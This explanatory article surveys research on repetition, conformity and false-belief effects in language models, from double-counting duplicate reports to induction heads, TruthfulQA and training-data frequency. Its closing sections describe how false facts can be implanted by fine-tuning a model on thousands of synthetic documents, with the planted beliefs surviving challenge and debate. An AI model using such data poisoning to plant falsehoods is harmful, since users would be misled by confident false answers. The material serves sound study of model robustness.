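| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

An ideal reader would show no change in the first two columns and a rise in the last. GPT-5.4 came close. Repetition noticeably swayed Claude Opus 4.7, and the repeated report and the extra speaker together moved it as much as a separate observation did. GPT-6 Sol moved away from a claim when the report supporting it appeared twice, which is also a mistake because a copy isn't evidence either way.

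A model's response to independence also depended on what else the scenario contained. In another part of the study, Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' track records and the clarity of the evidence as well as its independence. Independence then had an effect of 70.2 points on GPT-5.4 but only 0.7 on GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol relied on track records instead, and swapping the records of two conflicting sources reversed its choice every time.

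### Knowing that two reports share an origin

A model can recognise that two reports share an origin and still count them separately. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* with medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. In one example, the model first reads the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. Of two further papers, one is a later analysis of the STRIVE patients and the other reports a separate trial, ARISE.

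The researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two papers was independent of the first. It answered correctly in all ten runs for each of three treatments. In separate runs, they gave it the first report and the later paper from the same trial, and asked it to assess the combined evidence on a form. It marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five runs for each treatment.

GPT-5.5 made this error only when the second paper had a different title and content, as real duplicates of evidence often do. Across nine sets of papers, it correctly recorded that an exact copy of a passage, or no new passage, added nothing. Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B made the same error in some of the cases where they had recognised the shared trial.

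The sample is small, since repeated runs of one prompt provide little evidence about other drugs. The result also concerns a box on a form, not the strength of the final verdict. A later analysis of the same trial may add useful detail, so a model can reasonably give it some weight, and the only error is calling it independent. Still, a doctor who read the form would think that two trials supported the treatment when there was only one.

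### Comparing answers with the exact probability

None of these tests has an exact figure for how far an independent report should move a model. Shao and colleagues supplied one by turning their setup into a test with 2,976 prompts. Each prompt described two sources with three reports each and stated the starting probability, how often reports were right and how strongly they depended on each other. The model had to give the probability that the answer was "yes", and the researchers calculated the correct probability from the same information.

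Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact probability in all but one or two prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When a source's reports were copies, Haiku counted three of them as about 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. Starting from even odds, it would give a probability of roughly 86% when the correct answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and more than half of its answers repeated the starting probability.

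The two open models in the test, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, overcounted copies more than Haiku did, counting three copies as 3.4 and 5.5 reports respectively. But the researchers had told these two models not to show any reasoning. When they gave Haiku the same instruction, 75 of its 998 answers were within 0.1 points of the exact figure, down from 375. Some double counting may therefore come from answering without working through the calculation.

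The near-perfect scores show that the best models can apply the rule, but the prompts made this much easier by stating all the numbers. In a later exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld the figures for dependence and described it only in words. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 prompts and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Nobody could match it consistently from a verbal description, so the misses aren't necessarily errors, but these results are closer to what happens with ordinary documents.

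### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried to reduce the effect with a prompt. They told models to assess which sources supported each answer and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The prompt strengthened the original source preferences, and it helped more when one user's table was repeated than when two users each gave a table. But in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking.

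They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B. The original model served as a teacher, and the researchers trained a student version to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher always receives the prompt without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer.

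The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The table shows the trained model's results, in percentage points, when prompted to consider the sources.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
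|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government or social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The claim that the method keeps at least 72.5% of the original preference comes from the first comparison. In the second, the preference for government nearly tripled, so the method did not preserve the original preference. The added prompt may have caused this increase, since it draws attention to the sources.

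It is less clear whether the trained model would still recognise real corroboration. The training examples repeated a table from the same source, and none had two sources agreeing. The model could have learned to ignore any second appearance of a table, even one from somebody who had checked the fact independently. The test would not reveal this, because it has no condition with clearly independent evidence. Schuster and colleagues also trained only one small model. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their setup, though it would be harder with real documents.

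### When a remedy discards real corroboration

Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, using only its earliest report. Whether this helped depended on how well the model had weighed the reports before. If six independent reports from two sources all agree and the starting odds are even, the exact probability is 97.6%, but counting one report from each source gives only 77.5%.

The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact probability, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every prompt. When the reports were independent, this raised their average score from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When the reports were copies, the instruction was correct and didn't raise their score, but they were already accurate without it.

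Haiku did overcount, and the same instruction worsened its average score by 0.0295 when the reports were independent and improved it by 0.0302 when they were copies. The effect changed from harm to benefit at a dependence between 0.3 and 0.6. A developer who doesn't know how related the documents are therefore can't assume that the instruction will improve even a model that overcounts.

A less rigid note told models that copies and rewordings add no information, and that other reports from one source should count according to how they arose. It did little damage, never raising the average score of the four commercial models by more than 0.0002. But when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did, lowering its score by only 0.0027.

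Grouping by study worked better in the medical test. Krishna and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 each trial's identifier and told it to combine evidence by trial. For two further treatments, the share of runs in which it counted another paper from the same trial as separate evidence fell from four in five to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B kept making the mistake in every run, so the instruction should be tested on the model that will use it.

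Developers can also group documents before the model sees them. In principle, this doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but grouping mistakes change the answer. Liu and colleagues presented 160 words from one document as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of evidence. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record, with the word count unchanged, reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. Wrongly merging separate sources can therefore remove about as much influence as wrongly splitting one source adds.

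Part of this effect came from the headings and labels around the text, since four records have more of them than one. When the researchers kept the headings, labels and total length equal, the changes shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and four of the 16 were no longer reliably different from zero.

The order of the records could matter more than how many there were. In an experiment with fictional products, presenting four independent product tests as separate records instead of merging them raised Qwen3-8B's support for the product by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other.

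Grouping also requires finding out which documents share an origin. Liu and colleagues wrote promotional texts for the same fictional products in different styles from a single brief. Software that looked for exact or nearly exact wording linked none of the texts, while a method that compared their meaning grouped all of them correctly. However, the texts followed deliberate templates, and one would also expect independent witnesses who are telling the truth to give accounts with similar meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that no method using only the text can always recover the origins, because the same words can come from one source or several.

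## Do models show these effects for the same reasons people do?

Nobody has shown that these effects have the same causes in models as in people. Some models shift their answers as people do, and a few of the conditions that strengthen the effects in people also strengthen them in models, but researchers who examined models' internal workings have not found a cause for either effect. The most plausible explanation for the illusory truth effect in models is that repeated text is easier for them to predict, much as repeated statements are easier for people to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. Several models conform more to a majority when told that others will see their vote, but this doesn't show that they want to fit in.

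### Three meanings of "mirroring"

When researchers say a model mirrors a human bias, they may mean only that its answers shift in the same direction as people's. A control condition and a comparison with people on the same items are enough to test this claim.

A stronger claim is that the shift depends on the same conditions in models as in people. To test it, researchers have to vary whatever strengthens or weakens the effect in people and check whether the model responds the same way. The results are mixed. Models conform more on harder questions, as people do, but a single ally helps people resist a majority far more than it helps most models. Rating a statement's truth beforehand cancelled the repetition effect in GPT-3, as it does in people, though perhaps only because GPT-3 copied its earlier rating.

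The strongest claim is that the shift has the same cause in models and people. Even a perfect match in the conditions that produce it wouldn't prove this. If one student works out sums and another copies her answers, both will do worse when the sums get harder, though only one is doing the arithmetic. To identify a cause, a researcher has to change the suspected process directly and see whether the effect changes too. Psychologists tested processing fluency this way by making unrepeated statements easier to read, or by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood. An equivalent experiment on a model would change the suspected process inside it without changing the repeated claim.

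### Copying from earlier text

Attention heads are components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type that continues repeated text, which they call an induction head. Suppose a model's context contains "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs", and the same sentence starts again further down. If each word is one token, the copying works like this:

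1. In the first copy, a head in an early layer of the model adds to each token a record of the token before it. The token "organs" now carries the information that it came after "pipe".
2. When the model reaches "pipe" in the second copy, the induction head, which is in a later layer, matches it with the record stored at "organs".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "organs" comes next.

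The process needs two layers because "organs" and the second "pipe" start with no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. It works for any tokens, even random ones, and doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models during training. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their use of context. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Their induction heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using context. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested copying with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Removing one group of connected heads ended almost all the copying, while the five known induction heads in that group accounted for only 60.8% of it. The result held in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion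 weights, so it is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words and their meanings. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it verbatim. Copying could therefore also explain any effect that reworded claims have on models. People, too, come to believe a claim more when it is repeated in different words.

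Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that models copied wrong answers from a prompt when they could otherwise have answered correctly. The researchers gave 11 models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, with up to 40 solved examples in the prompt. When the examples had wrong labels, the models became less accurate, and GPT-J tended to choose the specific wrong label that the examples supported. Shutting off GPT-J's later layers raised its average accuracy on these prompts from 37% to 48%, so the later layers caused some of the errors. Removing five attention heads that attended to the wrong labels, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, and had almost no effect when the labels were right.

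This kind of experiment can identify a cause, but here it explains only the copying of a wrong answer. Copying may well account for much of the drop in accuracy when Fastowski and Kasneci placed a false answer before each question. Perhaps it also accounts for some of the conformity that Question Distillation removed by replacing repeated answers with a summary. Even for wrong examples, copying isn't the whole process, since *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two further groups of heads that are involved and do something a step more complex than copying.

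The higher truth ratings for repeated claims are harder to explain. The repeated posts in Bouleimen and colleagues' feeds contained a claim but no rating of it, so the model had no number to copy, and something other than copying must have raised its ratings.

### Predictability as a kind of fluency

One possible explanation is that repetition makes a statement more predictable, and models treat predictable text as more likely to be true. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), ten repeats of a sentence made it much more probable in every model tested, which supports the first step. If the second also holds, repetition would raise truth ratings in models much as the fluency account says it does in people.

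The best evidence for the second step comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suspected that judges favour these answers because they find them easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text.

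Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Eight of those models judged the same pairs, with the answers in both orders. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.4%. The difference between these rates, 0.52, is GPT-4's self-preference score, the highest of the eight models.

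Some of that gap may not be bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the remaining pairs probably include many close calls and odd votes, where even a fair judge would often disagree with the voter.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by how much more predictable one answer was than the other. Two versions of Vicuna, one of Koala and a model based on Pythia favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and who had written the answer made little difference. Dolly and StableLM didn't fit this pattern. In separate tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did. The comparison with people is useful because predictable answers may also be clearer or better, and people would presumably reward that too.

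The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they couldn't test this explanation on the judge with the strongest self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may also reward answers that follow its own style. In one example, people preferred a plain list of blue items, but GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and the data used in later training as other factors in self-preference. Later training could make a style both predictable to a model and preferred by it, without the predictability causing the preference.

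This is a reasonable analogue of fluency, but not a close one. Both involve favouring text for its ease rather than its content. But Wataoka and colleagues asked the judges which answer was better, not which claim was true. The texts were also predictable because of what the judges had learned in training, not because they had appeared earlier in the context. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for a predictable token as for a surprising one, so any effect on its truth judgements could not come from saved effort. It would have to come from the probabilities or something related to them.

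Predictability also can't be the whole explanation if repetition makes text more predictable for every model, because GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't rise with repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that sentences that were more probable to begin with also became more likely to repeat, but repetition raises truth ratings least for statements that already seem true. Both findings can be true, because a probable sentence isn't always credible and ratings have a maximum.

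A direct test would be to reword new statements to make them more predictable without changing their meaning, then check whether their truth ratings rise. Researchers could also check whether the repeated statements whose predictability increases most also show the largest increases in truth ratings. No published study appears to have done either.

### Fitting in or using information

People may go along with a majority because they treat others' answers as evidence (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two influences in six models by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer.

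The prompt described a meeting with 19 other people in which the model privately preferred one fruit and several colleagues preferred the other. The ballot was secret in one version, and in the other everyone would see the model's name and vote. The colleagues' opinions carry the same information in both versions, so any extra conformity in the named ballot should come from having an audience. Deutsch and Gerard used the same contrast with people.

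When four colleagues disagreed with them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B conformed more in the named ballot. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot alone, but conformed substantially more when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review. It also conformed more with colleagues it would work with again. Llama 3.1 8B didn't conform in any of these conditions.

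The researchers tested informational influence by telling the models that the colleagues had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B then conformed more. This is sensible, because someone who knows the room is better placed to choose.

In a test closer to the bandwagon effect, the prompt described earlier meetings in which others had backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more than one with no such history, and the other two never conformed. Three of the four also followed a stranger more if the stranger wore the same colour of shirt as the popular speaker, while the fourth did the reverse.

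The results show that an audience affects several models' answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each condition used one wording. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but five of the models ran with little or no randomness, so the repeats are weak evidence about how the models would answer other questions. No version of the prompt left out the type of ballot, so it isn't clear whether an audience raises conformity or secrecy lowers it.

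"Sensitivity to an audience" describes this evidence more accurately than "wish". A person who votes with colleagues to avoid embarrassment has something at stake after the meeting, but these models would never see the colleagues again, and their private preference came from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the training text contains many accounts of people who go along with others in public, and the models continue the story in the usual way. Better evidence for something like a wish would be a model that pursued acceptance by several different means, including in situations unlike any familiar story.

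### Looking for causes in activations

Bito and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for signs of two separate processes. Just before the model wrote its vote, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They subtracted the activations for the secret ballot from those for the named ballot, and the activations for uninformed colleagues from those for informed colleagues. They compared the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

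The similarity was below zero in roughly the first 25 layers and rose quickly in the last five. Bito and colleagues, who describe the analysis as ongoing, suggest that the model represents normative and informational conformity differently. But one pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting, so the two differences in activations would probably be dissimilar even if the model never conformed. A better comparison would use several wordings of each condition and contrast runs in which the model conformed with runs in which it didn't.

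Huang and colleagues had the same problem in *CogBias*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict which of two conditions it is in. Their first probes distinguished biased prompts from controls with over 99% accuracy, but the probes were detecting an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the controls. The probes worked even at the first layer, where a model has done almost no processing.

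The researchers then added similar guidance about a mental shortcut to both prompts, describing the shortcut as reliable in one and warning against it in the other. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the biases have their own directions in the model's activations. But the prompts still differed in wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting the warning, whether or not the model's answer was biased. For biases in judgment, the new probes averaged 99.8% across all 80 layers. They must therefore have worked well in the early layers too, which Huang and colleagues had treated as a sign of a problem the first time.

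They also tried to reduce the biases by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

Here h represents the activations at one layer, v is the direction associated with the bias, and α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, steering reduced the study's bias score by 26% to 32%, but random directions worked about as well. Across two models and four families of bias, the learned directions lowered the score by an average of 0.120 and random ones by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons showed a reliable difference, and the random directions did slightly better in three. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked nearly as well on the others.

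Steering therefore seems to reduce measured bias by disrupting the model in general. The side effects can be large. Steering Qwen2.5-72B against biases in judgment lowered its scores on 25 ability tests by an average of 19 percentage points. These results don't show what causes any of the biases.

They provide even less evidence about the bandwagon and illusory truth effects. Huang and colleagues did not test illusory truth. Two of their datasets include bandwagon tests, but they used one only to measure the effect of answer order and reported no separate bandwagon result for the other.

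### Role-play, prior knowledge and wording

A model may show a human pattern because it is imitating a person. Bouleimen and colleagues told models that they were social media users, and Bito and colleagues gave them a job and coworkers. A questionnaire like the one Griffin and colleagues used can also prompt imitation, because a model trained to continue text may fill it in as a typical person would. One control is to run the test with no role, with the role of a careful fact-checker, and with a request to predict how people would answer. If the effect appears only when the model is imitating people, it reflects what the model has learned about them rather than how it normally judges claims. Role-play can't fully explain the bandwagon effect, since many models used as judges sided with an invented majority when their only role was to compare answers.

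Models may also have been trained on descriptions of the experiments. Asch's study is in many textbooks, and the training text may describe the illusory truth effect many times. New statements, like those Griffin and colleagues wrote, prevent a model from repeating published ratings, but it could still apply a general rule that repeated claims seem truer. Bouleimen and colleagues add that the training text may contain claims similar in meaning to the test statements, and they recommend invented statements that it couldn't contain.

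A stronger control is to test a prediction that nobody has published. Griffin and colleagues partly did this, since no earlier study of the effect had reported their full set of scale pairings. GPT-3 matched people on these pairings, which simple recall of a published result is unlikely to explain. However, a model that had learned that the effect was about truth might still have produced the match.

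The third objection is that a model may be reacting to wording. CogBias's first probes show how easily the effect of an added instruction can be mistaken for a bias. Researchers can answer this objection by using several wordings of each cue, as well as irrelevant sentences and swapped cues like those in CoBBLEr. Few of the studies that compare models with people use all of these controls.

### Models as stand-ins for people

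Griffin and colleagues best answer these objections by arguing that language models can be useful for studying people without working the way people do. They compare the models to the mice used in drug research. Mice differ from people in many ways, but their responses to drugs often predict people's, and experiments on them are cheaper and less restricted.

Griffin and colleagues support this with a second experiment, based on a study by Bos and colleagues of 7,286 people in 15 countries. Participants read a news article about falling purchasing power, and some versions blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Bos and colleagues expected blaming immigrants to make the article more persuasive, but it made the article slightly less persuasive, by 0.118 points on a seven-point scale. Griffin and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,153 simulated participants and also found a drop, of 0.927 points.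 A model that only followed the researchers' theory would have shown an increase.

The match is weaker in other respects. GPT-3's drop was nearly eight times the human one. Feeling deprived made both kinds of blame more effective at increasing people's willingness to act, but GPT-3 showed no such pattern. Bos and colleagues had already published their results, so GPT-3's training data may have included them. Training on human feedback may also have made GPT-3 rate anti-immigrant text harshly, which would produce a drop as in people, but for a different reason.

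The comparison with mice also depends on a shared cause, because drugs that work in mice often work in people when the two species share the relevant physiology. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that models have no such evolutionary link to people, and base their comparison on shared language instead. Without a shared cause, a model can still predict people's behavior well in conditions where researchers have compared the two, but there is less reason to trust its predictions in new conditions. For example, a researcher who simulated a jury with the models that Soffer and colleagues tested would probably underestimate how much one dissenter matters.

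## Do claims repeated in training data become a model's answers?

Most of the experiments described so far repeated a claim in a model's context. Repeating a claim in the training text changes the model's weights instead, and a claim repeated often enough can become the model's answer even if it is false. Models from 2021 repeated common myths, and researchers have since implanted false beliefs by training models on thousands of documents that assert them. Little of this is clearly an illusory truth effect, because text that repeats a claim usually also adds apparent evidence for it.

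### Why training rewards frequent statements

In pretraining, a model receives a penalty for each token: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have" 100 times. In 80 passages the next word is "bad", as in "bad luck", and in 20 it is "broken", as in "broken glass". If the model gives "bad" a probability of q and "broken" the rest, its average penalty is:

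L = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. A model that gave the true completion a probability of 80% instead would have a penalty of 1.33. The formula doesn't depend on which completion is true, so training pushes the model to match the counts. If the software then always picks the most probable token, the model will always answer with the claim that appears in 80% of the passages.

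The surrounding text can change the probability of each completion. Suppose 25 of the passages come from household safety guides, and 17 of those continue with "broken". A model that recognises such guides will give "broken" a probability of 17/25, or 68%, in text that reads like a safety guide, but only 3/75, or 4%, elsewhere. Later training can also make the true completion more likely, for example if annotators prefer accurate answers, without teaching the model anything new about mirrors.

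Repeating the superstition in a prompt also makes "bad" more likely, but only in that conversation. Griffin and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect in people weakens as the time between exposure and rating grows, but time alone doesn't weaken what a model has learned in training.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94% of a sample of 250.

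Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror." Small models scored well partly because their answers contained so little information, and any answer without a false statement counted as truthful, even "No comment". But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow evasive answers, although no model reliably did better than guessing.

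Lin and colleagues attributed the trend to larger models being better at learning their training text, including its myths. Odd wording could also have caused the errors, especially as the researchers had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. GPT-Neo/J also showed the downward trend, though the researchers hadn't used it to choose the questions. However, they didn't count how often each myth appeared in the training text, so the link to frequency is an inference.

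The finding about size describes models from 2021. An updated version of TruthfulQA with two choices per question came out in January 2025, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on it. Much stronger models have been released since, so the test probably no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

A high score on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may also reflect patterns in the answer options. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on that version without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using six surface features could often pick the right answer in the two-choice format too. Their cleaned version keeps only 476 of 790 pairs, according to the paper's project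 page.

Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date, as *HalluLens* (2025) points out. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the test's authors acknowledged mistakes but said that almost all such benchmarks have them. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

### Familiar conclusions and frequent facts

A model's memory of a claim can influence its answers even when the task is only to reason from a given text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three models whether a conclusion followed from a premise. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The researchers then swapped in random premises, so the conclusions hardly ever followed, but the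 models still answered that some did. They were about twice as likely to give this answer when they recognised the conclusion as true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B).

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that repetition in training data parallels the illusory truth effect. The study is weak evidence for that. McKenna and colleagues measured familiarity by asking each model whether the conclusion was true, not by counting how often it appeared in training. A model might know a conclusion that appeared in only a few documents. The models' error was also in judging whether an argument works, which looks more like the human tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

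Another of their experiments did vary frequency, but of names rather than claims. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences in the original sentences. When the researchers replaced the names with others that are rare in news text, it recognised 66.5%, and with common names only 55.3%. Changing the names didn't change the logic, so GPT-3.5 had evidently relied on what it had memorised about the original names. Frequent exposure to the new names in training also seems to have interfered with its answers.

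Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The counts only roughly measure how often the training data answers a question. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

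Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so the researchers tested this in two ways. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. But the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this shows only that rare facts aren't harder to look up. The stronger test was to train a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, most of which the model already got wrong.

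More recently, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in pretraining. Both studies counted support for correct answers, so they show that models need many mentions to learn a truth, but not what happens when a falsehood is mentioned more often than the truth.

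### When true and false answers compete

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, created this competition by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. He measured how much probability a model gave to the right solution compared with every wrong one that could have appeared:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

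If right and wrong solutions are equally common in the training data, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears there scores 50%. Comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time would be misleading. If the wrong solutions were split evenly among ten answers, each would get 5%, and the right answer, at 50%, would be more likely than each of them even though the model had no preference for truth.

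When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the right solution a share of 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter. Models with up to 3.08 billion weights also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. With one false rule of a different design, however, the right solution's share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

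The models usually preferred consistent falsehoods to the truth when the falsehoods were in the majority. They preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had much less effect. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution still had a share of 36.1%, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict.

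Common myths are more like the consistent rule, because people tell them in much the same way each time. The models in that experiment were small and trained only on mathematical problems, so the figures don't carry over to a chatbot. Still, a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Models showed no preference for the original text over a version that consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo.

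False claims in further training seem less likely to change a model's answer when it already knows the right one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 facts in many styles, such as social media posts and encyclopedia entries. Part of the text was false. For example, it called a hockey puck a ball. The table shows how often the models then gave the false answer.

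| False share of the new text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Only the two highest shares of false claims flipped over 55% of answers, although the paper's abstract says that shares from 50% to 100% did. When true and false claims were evenly mixed, the models gave false answers well under half the time, perhaps because of what they had learned in pretraining.

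The shifts often came suddenly after long stretches without change, whereas Hassan and Barber found a gradual curve in people. Part of the difference comes from the measure, which records only which of two answers is more probable, so a slow drift in the probabilities would show up as a sudden switch. Training for more than 1,000 steps also damaged the models. Their justifications for false answers broke down into loops and fragments, and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. Their TruthfulQA scores stayed mostly stable, which suggests that the test can miss false beliefs outside its list of myths.

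Models also use style to choose between conflicting claims in training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models learn more readily from formal text with few spelling mistakes. The researchers could create or remove such preferences by changing how often text with a given feature agreed with the majority of the data. So a model can learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the majority and give their claims more weight, without being told which claims are popular.

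### Implanting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply a model can come to believe a falsehood. For each of 24 false facts, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true. These were about 500 tokens long and included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time.

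They measured belief in three ways:

- Use in other tasks: a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Resistance to challenge: the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that asserted the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
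- Internal signs: they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for true statements.

All but the least plausible implanted facts did well on all three. Models used these facts in tasks that never mentioned them, and often defended them in the debates with details from the training documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

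Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, differed consistently between implanted falsehoods and true statements. The result depended on how plausible the falsehoods were.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | No |
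| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The detectable difference could come from the invented documents' unusual style rather than from disbelief. But models trained on the glaring errors also behaved inconsistently. The one trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

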